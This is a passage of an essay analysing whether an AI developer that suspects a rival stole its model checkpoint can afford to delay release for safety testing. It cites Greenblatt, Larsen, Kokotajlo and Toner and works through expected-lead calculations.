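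The delay could barely shrink the developer's lead if the rival depends on the developer for its progress. Greenblatt and Larsen's draft describes an early slowdown as "basically free" when American companies coordinate, their security is bad, and most of China's progress comes from leaked models and algorithms. A rival in that position would catch up with the last checkpoint and then have nothing new to copy. Kokotajlo also thinks that slowing American progress would let China catch up only a little, though he says he hasn't worked this out in detail. Toner's testimony is a reason not to rely on this completely. She told senators that Chinese researchers are genuinely innovative and that it would be a mistake to assume their advances rest solely on theft.

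Before concluding that it would lose nothing by delaying, the developer would need evidence of how much the rival can do by itself, such as whether the rival's models kept improving when the developer released nothing new. It would also have to consider competitors that stole nothing, because an American company one month behind could overtake it during the delay unless that company paused too.

If the thief still has access, restarting training before cutting it off would give the rival the next model as well. The decision may also depend on what the tests are for. If they are meant to check whether the model could help with cyberattacks, the results become more urgent, because the rival may already be able to use it that way. If they are meant to find hidden faults before the model helps train its successor, the theft doesn't make those faults any less likely.

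The developer also knows only that a theft is probable. If it puts the chance at 70 percent and expects the rival to improve the copy at half pace, its average lead after the delay is 0.9 months. But the actual lead would be three months if there was no theft and zero if there was, so the developer has to decide whether it could accept each outcome.

How long the developer can delay for testing also depends on how much lead it wants to have left. Suppose the rival has the one-month-old checkpoint and the developer needs to be at least one month ahead when testing ends. The developer can then delay by only one month if the rival improves the copy at half the developer's pace, but by up to five months if the rival can only run the copy.
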